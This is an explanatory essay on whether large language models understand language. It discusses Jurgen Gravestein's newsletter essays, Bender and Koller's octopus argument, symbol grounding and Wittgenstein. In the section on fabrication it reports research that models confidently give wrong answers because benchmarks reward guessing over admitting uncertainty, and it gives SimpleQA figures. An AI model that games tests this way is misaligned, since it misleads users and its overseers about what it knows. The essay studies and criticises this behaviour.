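# Jurgen Gravestein on Whether Language Models Understand Language

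## Jurgen Gravestein and the question of machine understanding

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Companies usually train such a network further to work as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether these systems understand language or only continue it plausibly. The sceptical answer is simpler, because the basic training task is rudimentary and a system could make some progress on it by learning which words tend to follow which. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the deflationary view and argue against it using what researchers have found inside the models.

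Jurgen Gravestein comes to the dispute as a conversation designer, someone who works out how an AI assistant should talk so that people find it natural and helpful. According to the Conversation Design Institute's author page *Jurgen Gravestein*, he was the institute's "employee number one" and helped global enterprises design and deploy their assistants. He has since become a Delivery Solutions Architect at NiCE Cognigy, which sells AI agents for customer service. He also writes *Teaching computers how to talk*, a newsletter on AI, language and philosophy. He says, in a description reproduced on the directory Sidestack, that he has trained more than 100 conversational AI teams and has been teaching computers how to talk since 2018.

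People in that trade long used the word "understanding" in a modest sense. Before LLMs, a typical customer service program sorted each message into one of a fixed set of purposes, such as a change of address, and returned a reply that a designer had written in advance. Nobody had to ask whether the program knew what an address was, but that question is harder to avoid with an LLM, which composes its own replies.

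### The essays

Gravestein published six pieces that bear on understanding in *Teaching computers how to talk* between April 2024 and November 2025. This section describes the argument of *The Intelligence Paradox*. It describes the other five pieces only from their titles and subtitles, which give their subjects but not the positions they take.

- *The Intelligence Paradox*, 8 April 2024. Argument, with commentary on a research article by Luciano Floridi and Anna C. Nobre about the vocabulary of AI.
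- *What AI Engineers Can Learn From Wittgenstein*, 3 June 2024. Argument, to judge by the title; Ludwig Wittgenstein was the philosopher who tied the meaning of words to their use.
- *The Hallucination Problem*, 4 November 2024, with the subtitle "The biggest unsolved problem in AI". Probably argument. "Hallucination" is the field's word for false statements that a model produces fluently.
- *LLMs Are Unreliable Narrators*, 14 April 2025, with the subtitle "A closer look at AI research by Anthropic". Commentary on research.
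- *Preprint: Human Ignorance Is All You Need*, 14 October 2025, with the subtitle "Drawing upon the foundational work of Dunning and Kruger (1999)". Apparently satire: the title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's LLMs, and Dunning and Kruger studied people who overrate their own competence.
- *A Conversation Between A Philosopher and an AI Researcher*, 19 November 2025, with the subtitle "About AI as a new kind of cultural and social technology". A dialogue, and probably argument.

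Gravestein also writes about AI companionship and apparent consciousness, for instance in *AI Is Not Your Friend* (March 2025) and *Claude Opus' Welfare Assessment* (May 2025).

### What "only predicts text" means

In *The Intelligence Paradox*, Gravestein starts from the remark that "people are next-token-prediction machines, too", which he finds strange. People on both sides of the dispute use the term "next-token prediction" loosely, but it has an exact definition. It means using the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

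Take a phrase that Beckmann and Queloz use, "The best pet is a", and suppose that the model had only three tokens to choose from. (Real models have tens of thousands or more.) The network computes a score for each candidate. A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities: raise the number *e* to the power of each score, and divide each result by the sum of all three. With invented scores, the outcome looks like this:

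| Candidate token | Score | Probability | Training penalty if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| cat | 1.4 | 0.34 | 1.07 |
| goldfish | −1.0 | 0.03 | 3.47 |

To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer. In training, the text already contains the right next token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. If the text goes on with "cat", the penalty is 1.07, and the training procedure adjusts the network slightly so that it would give "cat" a higher probability. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

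The procedure doesn't specify how the network arrives at its scores. One way is to count. If "The best pet is a" occurs 100 times in the training text, and "dog" follows 63 times, then "dog" gets 0.63. Older systems called n-gram models worked like this, with a window of a few words. If the text is instead "My son is allergic to fur. The best pet is a", a counting model that looks back five words still gives "dog" 0.63. A longer window helps little, because those exact eleven words may never have occurred in the training text. A model that predicts well in this case has to move probability from "dog" and "cat" to "goldfish", and for that it needs something inside it that functions as knowledge of which animals have fur.

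Whether that something counts as understanding is a separate question. Beckmann and Queloz stress the more limited point that one can infer little about a model's mechanism from its training task. They do not claim that the mechanism is always impressive. Research has shown that LLMs sometimes memorise passages word for word, learn n-gram statistics and rely on shallow rules of thumb. The extreme case is "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. How closely a given model resembles Blockhead on a given task is an empirical question about its internal workings.

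Assistants also go through later training, in which success is no longer measured against the collected text. In training on human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers. Developers commonly fit a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the LLM to make answers with high predicted ratings more probable. The ratings bring human judgement into the system, but only about finished answers. In the LessWrong forum thread *Is Wittgenstein's Language Game used when helping AI*, a commenter guesses that the paid raters worked from criteria such as being helpful and friendly and avoiding slurs, and that they had probably not heard of Wittgenstein. This is only a guess, but it is hard to see how a rater could check anything deeper, since a good answer looks the same on the screen whatever produced it.

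Training on checkable tasks replaces the rater with a test. For example, the model writes out many attempts at calculating 17 × 24. A program compares each final number with 408, and the training procedure raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that reached it. For software, the check can be whether the code runs and passes its tests. Because the reward depends on the result, the model can get it by using steps nobody has written down before as easily as by copying them from a textbook.

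"Only predicts text" is therefore accurate about the output of a finished assistant, which is still a probability for each possible next token, but misleading about what those probabilities mean. After the later training, 0.63 for "dog" is no longer simply an estimate of how often people write "dog" at that point. It also reflects which tokens tended to lead to rewarded answers. When people use the phrase to mean that a model only matches word sequences, they are making a claim about its inner workings, which requires evidence from inside the model rather than a description of the training task.

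### Three senses of "understand"

The word "understand" is just as ambiguous. People who ask whether a model understands language may be asking whether it uses language competently, whether its words refer to anything, or whether it has experiences, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Competent use means doing what a capable speaker does with language, such as answering the question someone asked, following an instruction, inferring what a sentence implies, and noticing when a sentence makes no sense. Fluency alone is not enough. The Conversation's *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch* gives an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020. Given the opening "Peanut butter and feathers taste great together because", GPT-3 continued that "they both have a nutty flavor". The grammar is fine, but a competent speaker would have objected to the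 premise. People can test for this kind of competence, and a newer model may pass where an older one failed.

A test based on performance alone doesn't address how the performance is produced, so Blockhead would pass too. Some philosophers therefore ask for more than performance. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, which shows in how a system handles new situations and questions about what would happen if something were different. On their account, competent answers count more toward understanding when a unified inner organisation produces them than when a lookup table does.

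Reference is the relation between words and the things they are about. Understanding "goldfish" in this sense requires some grasp of the fish itself, not only of the words that tend to surround its name. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models* builds on this contrast. It uses "context" for the broad setting of a text, including the world in which people live, and "co-text" for a text's numerical relationships to other pieces of text. LLMs transform co-text, and people find the result meaningful. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the models understand meaning, since that would require embedding the text in the broader context of human language use. The "stochastic parrot", a 2021 metaphor for a system that joins linguistic forms by probability without reference to meaning, expresses a similar doubt.

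One argument against this starts from how models are trained. The training text describes the Golden Gate Bridge as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", as an Art Deco marvel and as an orange bridge, in many languages. A model will predict that text better if it learns to treat all of these as descriptions of one thing. Researchers found an internal representation of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. It was a pattern of activity that became strong when the bridge came up, in different languages and even in images. But a sceptic can reply, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, that a pattern may track the bridge very reliably without being *about* the bridge in the way a person's concept is. Any system that compresses text well will contain patterns that correlate with what the text describes. So the disagreement is partly over what a model contains and partly over what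 reference requires, and experiments alone can settle only the first part.

The remaining sense concerns whether the system experiences the meaning of a sentence, as a person does when they suddenly get a joke. Good performance is weak evidence of such experience. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness* draws on research into unconscious processing in the human brain, which can produce complex, goal-directed and even emotionally responsive behaviour without awareness. If people can behave this way unconsciously, a sympathetic paragraph from a chatbot does not show that the chatbot feels sympathy. Specialists disagree widely about whether and when AI could become conscious. The book *AI and Consciousness* names Block, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the linguist Emily Bender among those who regard AI consciousness as far off, if it is possible at all. It also cites a 2024 survey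 of 582 AI researchers, of whom 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100.

A case from Gravestein's line of work shows how the senses of "understanding" differ. A customer writes to a shop's AI assistant, "The parcel was soaked and the lamp is dead." The assistant apologizes, warns the customer not to plug the lamp in while it is wet, asks for the order number and offers a replacement. By any ordinary test it has used the language competently. It took "dead" to mean broken, connected the water with the fault, and identified a danger the customer had not mentioned.

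The assistant has never seen a lamp lit or touched one, so it is debatable whether it knows what a lamp is. A sceptic will say that "lamp" is, for this system, a token with a certain place among other tokens, and that the customer supplies the meaning. Someone less sceptical might point out that the order number leads to a database entry for a real lamp, and that the assistant's next message may cause a warehouse to send another. This connects words to things, although the company's software and staff do most of the connecting, and whether such a connection is enough is open to argument. The exchange gives no evidence about whether the system has experiences, because the reply could be word for word the same either way.

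Of the six essays, only *The Intelligence Paradox* can be placed among these senses by its text. It deals with competent use, specifically what people infer from it. Gravestein holds that people treat fluency as a proxy for intelligence and so overrate systems that talk well. He describes what an LLM does as "mimicry combined with near-perfect recall". He does not explain how words attach to things or ask whether a model experiences anything. He uses the phrase "illusion of understanding" about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked from simple pre-programmed responses. Judging by its title, the Wittgenstein essay also concerns use. The subject of *The Hallucination Problem* touches on reference, since a false statement is a mistake about the things its words stand for. The titles of the other three do not point to any one sense.

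## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Doubts like the sceptic's about the lamp rest on a well-known argument by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is given. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) When they wrote, the leading models were BERT and GPT-2, and other researchers had begun to say that such models "understand" sentences.

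### The argument from form

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They write it as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to evoke. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent of getting the listener to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*.

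Listeners do this with the help of conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same wherever people use it. A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. For the rest, listeners make inferences about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener needs more than a knowledge of English to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat.

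The argument then goes as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, in particular the intents of speakers.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from the form.
3. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training data contain form and nothing else.
4. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn M or C.

Conclusion: a language model cannot learn meaning, and so cannot understand language.

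The argument depends mostly on premise 4. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay that reconstructs the argument, explains the premise: people interpret a sentence using a great deal of knowledge from outside language, none of which is in the sentence itself. Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. These findings are good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about what a very different learner could extract from vastly more text.

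### The octopus

Bender and Koller illustrate premise 4 with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict accurately how B will reply to A. It has never seen the islands, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

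One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O manages small talk, which is mostly social and only requires coherent replies. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how building it went. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't build anything from the instructions. But B had often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied.

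Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon. To help her, O would have to connect her words to real objects and reason about what those objects can do. Bender and Koller write that O would give itself away at this point if the bear had not eaten A first. They tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

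The catapult scene shows how O goes undetected for so long: A supplies the meaning of its messages herself. People who write English sentences nearly always mean something by them, so she assumes that her correspondent does too.

The bear scene adds a prediction that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This has held up poorly, since today's assistants can easily suggest what to do with sticks and a bear. They are not a clean test because their training is not purely textual, but segyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the evidence contradicts the sceptical view even for models that learned only from text.

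Bender and Koller considered whether O could keep replying plausibly without learning meaning. They answered that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner can also generalise, so the model that gives "goldfish" a higher probability after reading about a fur allergy need not have memorised that sentence.

A sceptic can accept that a system performs well and still deny that it understands. Bender and Koller leave themselves this option when they discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who takes this option can no longer use the octopus's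 failure with the bear as evidence that it lacks understanding, since they wouldn't have accepted success as evidence that it understood.

### The symbol grounding problem

The octopus thought experiment has a precursor in the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Suppose you know no Chinese and try to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition may be correct, but each one only leads you to more characters you don't understand. For the words to mean something to you, some of them must be connected to things without relying on other words. Harnad calls this connection grounding.

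A word can be grounded through other words that are already grounded, without its own direct link to perception. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then identify the first zebra they see. A text-only model has read many such descriptions, but it has only text to go on for "horse" and "stripes" too.

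In a conversation with ChatGPT in *Language Writ Large*, Harnad says that LLMs don't understand, but he wants to know how they perform so remarkably without understanding. A large part of his explanation is that the models rely on the grounding of the people who wrote the text. Those people could see and handle what they described, and their descriptions preserve much of how the world is organised. If he is right, text contains far more information about the world than the octopus story suggests, but the model lacks the link from that information to the things themselves.

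### What the "stochastic parrot" added

A year after Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, introduced the metaphor of the language model as a stochastic parrot. Bender and Koller had argued that a model cannot learn meaning from form alone. The metaphor adds the claim that the model works by recombining sequences it has seen.

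The phrase soon spread much further than the paper. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts that the original paper made a reasonable case about the models of its day, but objects that nobody defined the idea clearly before it became a meme. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) examine plausible readings of the slogan and conclude that none of them implies a basic limit on cognition or grounding. Their conclusion removes one reason to think that models cannot be grounded, but it does not show that they are.

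Most of the 2021 paper is about other dangers. Training large models is expensive and uses a lot of energy. The datasets are too big to document properly, and they contain the prejudices of the web. These warnings don't depend on the parrot claim, since a model that understood every word would still use a lot of energy and could still have learned racist associations. The only warning closely tied to understanding is that readers will mistake fluent text for a message from someone who means it.

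Bender has kept defending the phrase "stochastic parrot". In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he was one, "and so r u". In *You Are Not a Parrot*, New York Magazine's 2023 profile of her, Bender responds that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they talk down their own minds to match. This is a fair complaint about the comparison, but we don't learn much about the models from it.

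Her more substantial defence, also from 2023, is a thought experiment set in the National Library of Thailand. She asks whether you could learn to understand written Thai if you knew no Thai but had unlimited time and all the library's books, except those with pictures or with writing in any other language. Bender points out that the strategies people suggest tend to bring in knowledge from outside the books. That is true, and a model starts with less such knowledge than a person does. But no person could compare every sentence in the library with every other, so our sense of what we could learn there is a poor guide to what a model can learn.

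Bender's position is compatible with language models being useful. In lecture slides, Bender lists transcription, machine translation and grammar checking among the things they are good for.

### Replies to the premises

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject premise 1. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argue that much of meaning lies in conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts. "Debt" probably gets most of its meaning this way. There is no object to point to, but someone who knows that borrowing creates a debt, that repayment ends it and that a lender can forgive it has grasped most of what the word means. A model's internal states could be related to each other in the same way. Like Beckmann and Queloz, Piantadosi and Hill think we have to look inside the model to find out whether they are.

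Bender and Koller anticipated something like this, and reply that relations among forms and structures derived from forms are not meaning, because the core function of language is to convey intents. But this mostly repeats their premise. Words such as "left" and "right" provide a better objection. A learner could know that the heart is usually on the left and that most people write with the right hand, and get every sentence of this kind correct, but still be unable to tell which side is which. So although conceptual role seems to cover nearly all of the meaning of "debt", it seems to leave out something important about the meaning of "left".

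Premise 1 also ties meaning closely to intent. Startwords' *Mapping Latent Spaces*, a humanities response to the parrots paper, notes that in historical disciplines it is far from obvious that all meaning reduces to intention. A historian may learn how families lived from an old tax register, although no clerk meant to record that. If this is a way of understanding a text, premise 2 is too narrow as well.

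In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen start from a different tradition in philosophy. Hilary Putnam, one of its founders, said he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer in a similar way. The people who wrote its training data used "elm" to talk about elms, and this history may be enough for the model's "elm" to refer to elms too.

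This reply separates referring to a thing from recognising it. The octopus learned "coconut" from two people who used the word for coconuts, so on Mandelkern and Linzen's view its word might refer to coconuts even though it could never pick one out, much as Putnam's "elm" referred to elms. Bender could answer that Putnam intended to use the word as other English speakers do, and that a model intends nothing. The two sides would then disagree about whether borrowing a word from a community requires such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen defend only reference, which is less than Bender and Koller mean by understanding.

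Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument when it is applied to current assistants. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they accept that richer training data could teach some meaning. They illustrate this with two further thought experiments. In one, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on what happens when programs run, and then has to execute a program. In the other, a model is trained on English text and photos, with nothing linking the text to the photos, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are unfair because the training data lack what the tests require.

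Developers have since supplied much of what was missing by training models on images paired with text and letting them run code and read the results. Bender and Koller mention dialogues annotated for success as a possible source of grounding, and ratings from human feedback are similar. As segyges complains, people still use the argument against all LLMs, including those that meet Bender and Koller's own conditions for grounding.

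One of Bender and Koller's concessions also applies to text-only models. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't clear why this would be necessary. If a test says that add(2, 3) should equal 5, learning what "add" does would help a model predict the 5. Ordinary prose also contains many reports of what happened when somebody did something.

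Harnad thinks grounding requires more than pictures or program output. A system must be able to pick out the things that words name and act on them through senses and movement, so the test is ultimately one for a robot. A model that correctly labels photos of coconuts has part of this ability. The octopus and dictionary examples don't show how much of it a system needs before its words count as grounded.

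### Gravestein's different objection

Gravestein's reasons are different from Bender's, although his position can look like hers. In *The Intelligence Paradox*, he finds it strange to say that people are next-token-prediction machines too, which is nearly the same comparison as Altman's joke. But he doesn't mention parrots, the octopus or grounding in that essay.

Gravestein objects to the process. The image generator Midjourney can produce a picture in the style of the photographer Helmut Newton, but the picture will never be an original Newton, because Newton made his by holding a camera. Gravestein makes a similar point about learning, using figures from a paper shared by the writer Luiza Jarovsky. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or about 36.5 million in five years, while an LLM processes trillions of tokens within weeks or months. Rather than concluding that children learn more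 efficiently, Gravestein asks whether "learning" is the right word for what the model does, since the process stops after training and leaves the model able to "reproduce and remix" what was in the data.

Adding cameras and sensors would not resolve this objection. A robot that could see and touch but stopped learning when its training ended would meet much of Harnad's demand, but not Gravestein's. He wants an AI that learns how to learn and discovers the laws of the universe on its own. That is a very high bar, and one reader commented under the essay that they had not discovered any such laws themselves. The argument from process is also incomplete, because two very different processes can both count as learning, and Gravestein needs to say which differences matter and why. His best candidate is that the model stops learning, but this has more to do with how developers build and run LLMs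 than with any limit of text.

### Fabrication as a test case

Gravestein's *The Hallucination Problem* calls fabrication AI's biggest unsolved problem. Five days before it was published, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) had similarly described training models to give factually correct answers as an open problem. Gravestein's title and subtitle do not name a cause, but that April, in *The Intelligence Paradox*, he had attributed false output to bias or a lack of training data.

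Other writers connect the problem with grounding. Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* quotes the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar, who says that LLMs "lack physical grounding" and considers this one of their biggest problems. United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* describes a fabricated answer as the extension of a pattern "without a grounding in factual reality". Anandkumar is talking about the physical world, whereas the university's article is about whether an answer is based on facts. A model could copy the right date from a document without any contact with the physical world.

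*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains fabrication without mentioning senses or bodies. It compares writing a valid answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that reliably wrote valid answers could also be used as a judge, by counting as valid any answer it gave a high enough probability. So where no judge can tell valid answers from invalid ones, the model must sometimes write invalid ones. The paper puts the model's error rate at no less than about twice the judge's, minus some correction terms.

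For example, a model can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern, because nothing about their name reveals it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, then according to the paper, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Spelling, by contrast, follows regular patterns, and large models rarely misspell words, as OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out.

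This partly supports Gravestein's explanation, since rare facts are a kind of missing data. But the data need not be biased, and a model can fail to learn a fact that is in it. That is hard to reconcile with the "near-perfect recall" he attributes to LLMs in the same essay.

The statistics explain why a model can't reliably give a person's birthday, but not why it guesses instead of answering "I don't know". The researchers attribute the guessing to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below shows what the scores would be if a point were deducted for each wrong answer.

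| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly better than the newer model under the usual scoring, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI therefore wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests of honesty would not outweigh them. The figures are also evidence against the United Nations University's claim that such a system has no inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know". The newer model, which has no body, declined to answer about half the questions.

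Fabricated facts are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks grounding. A person who can see and touch the world would also get a stranger's birthday wrong if an examiner gave no credit for a blank answer. These errors are also hard to use in support of the octopus argument, because a birthday can be wrong only if the sentence is about a particular person. If the model's words refer to nothing, the model has not made a false statement, and the falsehood comes from the reader's interpretation.

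Anandkumar's diagnosis would be much more plausible if a model had every relevant description of a knot and still couldn't identify which end of the rope to pull. A wrong date that the model corrects once it has the relevant document is weaker evidence, because the model only lacked information that more text could supply.

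## Meaning as use: Gravestein's essay on Wittgenstein

Bender and Koller locate meaning in the speaker's intent, and Harnad looks for a connection between words and things. Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy instead starts from what people do with words. The lesson for engineers isn't clear from the title of Gravestein's June 2024 essay, *What AI Engineers Can Learn From Wittgenstein*, so this section describes Wittgenstein's idea and what other writers have made of it for LLMs, rather than reconstructing Gravestein's argument.

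In *The Intelligence Paradox*, Gravestein writes that "the main culprit" in people's confusion about AI "is language itself", not stupidity. One of his examples is "hallucination", a word psychologists use for a sensory experience that feels real but isn't, and which AI researchers borrowed for false text. Wittgenstein, whom the piece does not mention, also thought that many philosophical problems arise when people take a word out of its usual setting and expect it to work the same way elsewhere.

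### The builders

In his first book, Wittgenstein treated a sentence as a picture of a possible state of affairs. This works for "The parcel is wet", which is true if the parcel is wet, but not for orders, which aren't pictures of anything. Perone (2018) describes in *NLP word representations and the Wittgenstein philosophy of language* how such counterexamples led Wittgenstein to give up the picture theory and compare language to a tool.

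The *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953 after Wittgenstein's death, begins with simple imaginary languages. In one, a builder, A, and his assistant, B, have only four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When A calls out "Slab!", B brings a slab. If somebody had taught B the word only by pointing at a slab and saying its name, B wouldn't know whether to fetch the stone, count it or keep away from it. He knows what "slab" means in this language once he brings slabs when A calls for them. With different training, the same call could be a warning that a slab is about to fall.

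Wittgenstein called such a combination of words and activity a language game. His other examples include reporting an event, telling a joke and thanking someone. People usually quote the book as saying that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language", but Wittgenstein said this holds for a large class of cases, not all.

Anyone who builds a customer service assistant will run into this problem. A customer who writes "Can I cancel my order?" may be asking about the shop's rules or requesting a cancellation, and the right response depends on what the customer is using the words to do. If the customer only wanted to know the rules, an assistant that immediately cancels the order has made a mistake, however well it phrases the confirmation.

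Meaning as use also fits Gravestein's warning about judging intelligence by fluency, a habit that he notes leads people to underestimate those who stutter. In Wittgenstein's example of the builders, B would know the language perfectly even if he stuttered, as long as he always brought the right stone.

### What a record of use contains

If the meaning of a word is its use, then a large collection of text should reveal a lot about meaning, because it records how people used words. The linguist J. R. Firth made this connection in 1957, when he cited Wittgenstein on use and added that you know a word by the company it keeps. One of his examples was "ass" as an insult, which often follows "you silly". The underlying assumption is that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis.

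The simplest way to apply it is to count. Suppose that a small collection of text contains these words after the following phrases (the numbers are invented):

| Word | after "carry the" | after "concrete" | after "next" |
|---|---|---|---|
| slab | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| beam | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, and a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For "slab" and "beam" this is (8 × 7 + 9 × 6) / (√145 × √85), or about 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. For "slab" and "Thursday" it is 0.

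LLMs learn their vectors through prediction instead of counting, and these vectors can capture more than similarity. Reto Gubelmann (2023), in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, describes the well-known result that subtracting "male" from the vector for "king" and adding "female" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Models such as BERT then adjust a word's vector to the sentence around it, so "bank" in a sentence about loans gets a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about a river.

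The small table also shows how a record of use can mislead. It makes "slab" and "beam" look almost interchangeable, even though B's job is to tell them apart. More text would help distinguish the words, since it would show that people lay slabs flat and use beams to span gaps.

The kind of text matters, though. B never speaks, so a transcript of the building site would contain only A's calls of "Slab!", "Beam!" and "Pillar!" A model trained on thousands of these transcripts might predict the next call very well, but nothing in them would show that anybody carries a stone. Builders' manuals do describe what people do with slabs, and so does Wittgenstein's book. LLMs learn from a great deal of such explanatory text, so they have much better evidence about use than the transcripts would give them, though the evidence is better for some activities than for others.

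### Criteria that a model could meet

Gubelmann argues that systems like today's could in principle understand language. He adopts the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock's idea that intelligence is basically a skill. It shows in flexibility with new inputs and tasks, including the ability to learn a new task without help.

He uses Charles Taylor's notion of intrinsic rightness to explain what makes a skill linguistic. A rat can learn to run to the door marked with a triangle because there is food behind it, and its choice is right only because it gets fed. Someone who calls the shape a triangle is right because it is one, whether or not there is any food. On Gubelmann's account, a system understands language if it can perform such linguistic functions at or near the human level and can adapt to new ones. Reciting from memory or relying on shallow rules of thumb doesn't count.

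A history of rewards doesn't show that a speaker is still only after the reward. Children learn words partly through praise and correction, and Wittgenstein describes the builders' children as being trained to react to the calls. So an LLM isn't necessarily in the rat's position just because training rewards it for certain outputs.

In 2022, Gubelmann thought that no system met his criteria yet, although some came surprisingly close. His evidence included GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests on which models had passed the human baseline by a wide margin. He noted that a superhuman score on such tests does not mean superhuman performance in real conversation. Models like BERT also fell short on autonomy, because they needed additional training on examples of each new task. Current assistants do much better, since a user can invent a word game, explain it in a paragraph and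 start playing.

By Gubelmann's criteria, then, the case for understanding is stronger now than when he made it. It is weak on lasting adaptation, because an assistant that has learned the game may not retain it in the next conversation unless its developers have given it some form of memory. Gravestein's complaint that an LLM stops learning after training is a stronger objection to the claim that the model adapts lastingly than to the claim that it has learned what words mean.

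Gubelmann's criteria do not require experiences, a brain or a link between symbols and the world, which is his answer to Bender and Koller and to the symbol grounding problem. This answer will convince only those who accept the criteria, and he concedes in a footnote that most Wittgenstein scholars might not, because they think understanding involves a kind of normativity that in practice only humans have. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, also considers Wittgenstein's philosophy compatible with AI, but warns against equating AI with human intelligence.

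### Taking part

"Normativity" here means the difference between what people usually say and what it is correct to say. Wittgenstein illustrates it with a pupil who learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil does well up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. All the examples he has seen fit his version of the rule ("add two up to 1000, then add four") as well as they fit ours, so the examples alone can't make 1002 the right answer. On a common reading of Wittgenstein, 1002 is right because of a shared practice in which people teach the series, correct each other and accept correction.

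An LLM will write 1002. The scholars Gubelmann has in mind would say that its output agrees with the rule, but that following a rule takes more than this. It is hard to know what would satisfy them. Developers correct a model in training and users correct it in conversation, and the model often revises its answer and explains the mistake. If nothing a machine did could ever count as following a rule, the requirement to follow rules would no longer be about use.

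A better version of the objection concerns the rest of the speaker's life. Wittgenstein's friend Rush Rhees doubted that the builders could be speaking a language at all if they used their four words only on the job. They would have only a set of signals, because what they said at work would have no bearing on anything else they did. The same doubt applies to an assistant that receives the message "Slab!" and orders one from a warehouse. It plays B's part well enough, and it can also explain the word, joke about it and check a contract for slabs, which is far more than B can do. But it has no life outside these tasks, such as living in the finished house, for the word to bear on.

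Christoph Durt's distinction between context and co-text, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, helps explain the "Slab!" example. A single shout of "Slab!" has no co-text, because no other words surround it. Its meaning comes from the context, which includes the half-built wall, A's plan and B's job. A writer can turn some of this context into co-text by describing the scene, and an LLM can then use the description. Durt argues that people who credit LLMs with understanding mistake a part of context for the whole.

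This is a good reason not to treat text as a complete record of use, but it doesn't establish how much of the context a speaker needs. People who have never been to a building site learn what a lintel is from a sentence or two, and we don't usually say they fail to understand the word.

### A promise from a chatbot

Suppose the shop's assistant writes to the customer whose lamp arrived faulty: "I promise the replacement will reach you by Friday." "I expect it by Friday" would only report the assistant's expectation, but a promise also gives the customer a right to complain if the lamp doesn't come by then.

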